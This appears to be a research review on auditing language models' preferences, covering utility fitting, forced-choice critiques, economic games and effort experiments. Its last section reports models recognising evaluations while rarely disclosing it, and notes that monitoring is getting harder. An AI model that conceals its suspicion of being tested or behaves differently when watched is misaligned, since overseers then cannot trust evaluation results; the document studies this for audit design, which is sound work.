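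ModelSlant covers models released before 6 May 2025. Going by the version dates given earlier, only six of the 16 models qualify (three from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google and xAI). The average litmus scores by company are 0.33 for Google, 0.16 for Anthropic, 0.05 for OpenAI and 0.03 for xAI, where lower means more equal pay. Fish and colleagues compare the companies by eye and don't give a correlation coefficient. Two unrelated rankings of four companies would be identical one time in 24. Google's score comes from a single model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the lowest competency score of all 16, so the 0.33 may partly reflect poor execution.

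For later models, Fish and colleagues used an October 2025 study in which OpenAI found less political bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. The litmus scores moved in the matching direction, from between 0.00 and 0.07 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to 0.21 for GPT-5 mini and 0.23 for GPT-5. But this compares only one older group with one newer group, so anything else that changed between the two generations would correlate with political bias as well as the litmus scores do.

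Neither comparison shows that a preference for equality causes the political slant. The preference and the slant could both come from the same training text or the same human raters. OpenAI was also working to make its models more objective during this period, which might have changed how they handle any contested trade-off. Fish and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

Their newer scores imply forecasts that would allow a stricter test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69 and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.01, so raters should see much less Democratic slant in Gemini's answers than in Claude's.

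### From simple choices to social dilemmas

Abels and colleagues tested transfer between economic tasks more directly. They ran three recent models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) on 15 standard tasks, such as dividing money or paying to retire carbon permits, that each measure one preference. The models also played three games in which those preferences conflict. Players contribute to a common project in one game, contribute to reduce the risk of a shared loss in another, and draw on a resource that can collapse in the third.

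Abels and colleagues described preferences in the simple tasks and the games with the same formula. Leaving out a constant scale, it is

value = w₁ × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − w₂ × payoff gap + w₃ × environmental outcome

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. Suppose each token contributed to the common project returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, so the contributor loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.8. If only money matters, contributing is worthwhile when 0.8a exceeds 0.4(1 − a), which means *a* must be above one-third. An auditor who had inferred an *a* of 0.5 from simple choices would therefore predict that the model will contribute all its tokens.

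The partner in these games followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt. This avoids a problem with the ultimatum game, where a generous offer might reflect a belief that the other player would reject a lower one.

Preferences inferred from the 15 simple tasks did not consistently predict play in the games, although estimates from one game had some predictive value in the other two. The simple tasks' failure to predict play consistently is a serious problem for preference audits, because most audits use similar tasks in the hope of learning how a model will behave in more complicated settings.

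The transfer between games is encouraging, but the design may explain part of it. In all three games, the model chose a number from 0 to 10 in each round and received the same kinds of information about earnings and the environment. The fitted models also included habits such as repeating the previous move, which could carry over without any shared preference. Most of the data came from models given personas, such as a purely self-interested player. A selfish persona should give little in every game, so part of the transfer may reflect how consistently a model follows instructions, which is weak evidence about its default objective.

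### Forced choices and the neutral option

A much broader claim about transfer comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They fitted a random utility model in which the noise is normally distributed and can differ between outcomes. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μₓ and μᵧ and standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, then

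P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether these utilities predicted answers to other kinds of question. A lottery's utility should equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, and more capable models came closer to meeting this condition. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

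Both results go beyond predicting more of the same forced choices. However, even a model that only repeats what people usually write about a famous painting would be likely to name it in either format. Naming a painting also has no consequences, so the open-ended questions are still very different from real use.

The best-known result in the paper concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve of the form

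U(N) = c × ln N + b

to the utility of saving N people from each country. If two countries have the same *c*, the exchange rate between them is exp(difference in b / c). A rate of ten to one therefore means that the choice of country matters as much as a tenfold change in the number of people saved. If the model barely distinguishes between saving 10 people and saving 100, *c* is small, and even a slight tilt towards one country produces an extreme exchange rate.

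Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argued that the forced choice creates much of this apparent preference. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. GPT-4o ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair when a five-point scale included that option.

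Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noted that a model may deny favouring any country when asked directly, while its choices across many comparisons show a pattern. A neutral option may make it easy for the model to give the approved answer. They also swapped the order of the options and combined several wordings, so position bias alone can't explain their rankings. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recompute the exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't show how much a neutral option would change them.

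Neither format is obviously right. The forced ranking matters if it predicts how a model treats people from different countries in other tasks, even though the model selects "No preference" when it can. If the ranking doesn't predict this, "No preference" is the better description.

Other experiments by Khan and colleagues suggest that the format of a task is likely to affect an audit's results. They tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on opinion surveys and found that reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of text often shifted answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Requiring an explanation also changed how models rated job applicants' cover letters. Answers about a few cultural values predicted the rest little better than chance, but the same was true in data from people.

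An auditor could add a "no preference" option when asking a model to choose between two portfolios or two divisions of money. The results would support the fitted utilities if the model chose this option only when the two alternatives had nearly equal utilities. If it also did so when the utilities differed greatly, that would raise doubts about what the forced choices had measured.

### Whether preferred outcomes improve a model's work

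*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether a model works harder for an outcome that it ranks highly. It starts from the rankings described earlier, which the researchers fitted for seven models with the method of Mazeika and colleagues. The ranked outcomes include saved lives and political policies.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each comparison used two texts written for the same task and changed only the promised outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking for one text and the bottom third for the other. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome.

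In 8,400 such comparisons, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. The table shows this result alongside the controls.

| Prompt for the first text | Prompt for the second text | First text wins | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Highly ranked outcome | Ordinary prompt, funding a children's hospital project | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
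| Children's hospital project, with an appeal for maximum effort | The same project, without the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models had room to write better on these tasks, since an appeal for more effort easily beat the ordinary prompt. A preferred outcome did not beat it at all, and this can't be explained by the models already writing as well as they could. That explanation is more plausible for standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, where even the strongest appeal didn't raise scores, which is why the researchers turned to writing.

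Another form of the objection still stands. Training may have taught the models to write to the same standard for every user and cause unless someone asks for more. In that case, the models could have a real preference between outcomes without it affecting the quality of their work.

The size of the preference didn't seem to matter either. Larger gaps in utility did not produce higher win rates overall, and promising to save 1,000 people produced no better writing than promising nothing. Letting the models reason before writing gave similar results. Win rates were higher only at the very largest gaps, and that increase came entirely from the political policies. The researchers attribute it to models writing worse essays for policies they ranked low, similar to the drop in quality for harmful outcomes.

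The researchers conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence of an effect on behaviour in other contexts. This conclusion is too broad for the experiment, which measured only writing quality. An agent choosing between portfolios only has to pick the one it prefers, and doesn't need to try harder for it. The result is therefore good evidence against treating these rankings as motives, but much weaker evidence against using them to forecast other choices. The experiment also didn't involve greed aversion, risk aversion or patience.

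Other work suggests that models' choices are easier to forecast than their effort. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, find that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' reported motivation for a task with their choices, effort and performance, and finds that the reports agree with which tasks they choose. But a model's stated enthusiasm for a task may partly be a prediction of how well it will do. Changing only the promised outcome avoids this problem because the task stays the same.

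### From single tasks to sequences

If utilities predict choices beyond the original questions, the value of two tasks done in a row should be close to the sum of their separate values. One experiment tested this with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. The models chose between two tasks at a time from a set of twelve, which included writing a poem, designing a water filter and doing nothing. They then chose between sequences of two tasks. A two-option version of the random utility model gave every option a value, with doing nothing set to zero.

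The sum of the separate ratings correlated with the rating of the sequence, but far from perfectly. Haiku preferred many single tasks to doing nothing, yet preferred doing nothing to sequences of the same tasks. Adding the ratings can't predict this, because the sum of two positive numbers is never negative. Haiku's choices aren't irrational for this reason, since people can also enjoy one chore and object to two. But its ratings of single tasks can't reliably predict its choices about sequences.

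The choice of tasks probably made the correlation look stronger than it would be for ordinary work. Five of the twelve tasks were seriously harmful, such as designing a lethal virus. A model that avoided harm but had no preferences among the harmless tasks would still rank most sequences containing the harmful ones below the rest, which would produce a correlation. The size of the ratings also changed when the models had to answer in a fixed format. The models never carried out the tasks, so the experiment compares one set of hypothetical choices with another.

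### When a model suspects a test

Almost every choice in a preference audit has imaginary stakes, and models increasingly notice when a situation looks like a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives figures from AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. What a model says is therefore a poor guide to how often it suspects a test.

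These figures come from safety tests, and an economic question may arouse more or less suspicion. A model that suspects a test might give away half the pot because generosity costs nothing and looks good, or it might offer nothing because it takes the question for an economics exam, so the direction of the error is hard to guess. Suspecting a test is also different from recognising a famous experiment, since a model may think it is being evaluated even when it has never seen the question before.

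A change in how often a model suspects a test could also look like drift in its objectives. Suppose both the old and new versions of a model give away 50% of their money when they suspect a test and 10% otherwise. If the old version is suspicious in 40% of conversations and the new version in 90%, the average offer rises from 26% to 46%. The auditor would report a large rise in generosity even though both versions would treat real money the same way.

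None of the economic audits described here appears to have measured this effect. The nearest evidence comes from the writing experiment, where the researchers found that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their reasoning and more often treated the competition as real. They also note that harmful outcomes changed the quality of the writing, so the models did not ignore everything the prompt promised. Neither finding is conclusive, because models don't always disclose their suspicions, and one trained to avoid harmful projects may avoid them whether or not it believes they are real.

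An auditor could measure the effect of suspecting a test by presenting the same economic choice both as an obvious test and as part of a realistic job, such as drafting an offer from a company's files. After each choice, the auditor would use a copy of the conversation to ask the model for the probability that the situation was real. If choices differed between the two forms and the difference grew with the model's suspicion, the estimates from ordinary audits would need correcting. With an open-weight model, the auditor could also look for signs of suspicion in the activations, which would help when the model doesn't mention it.
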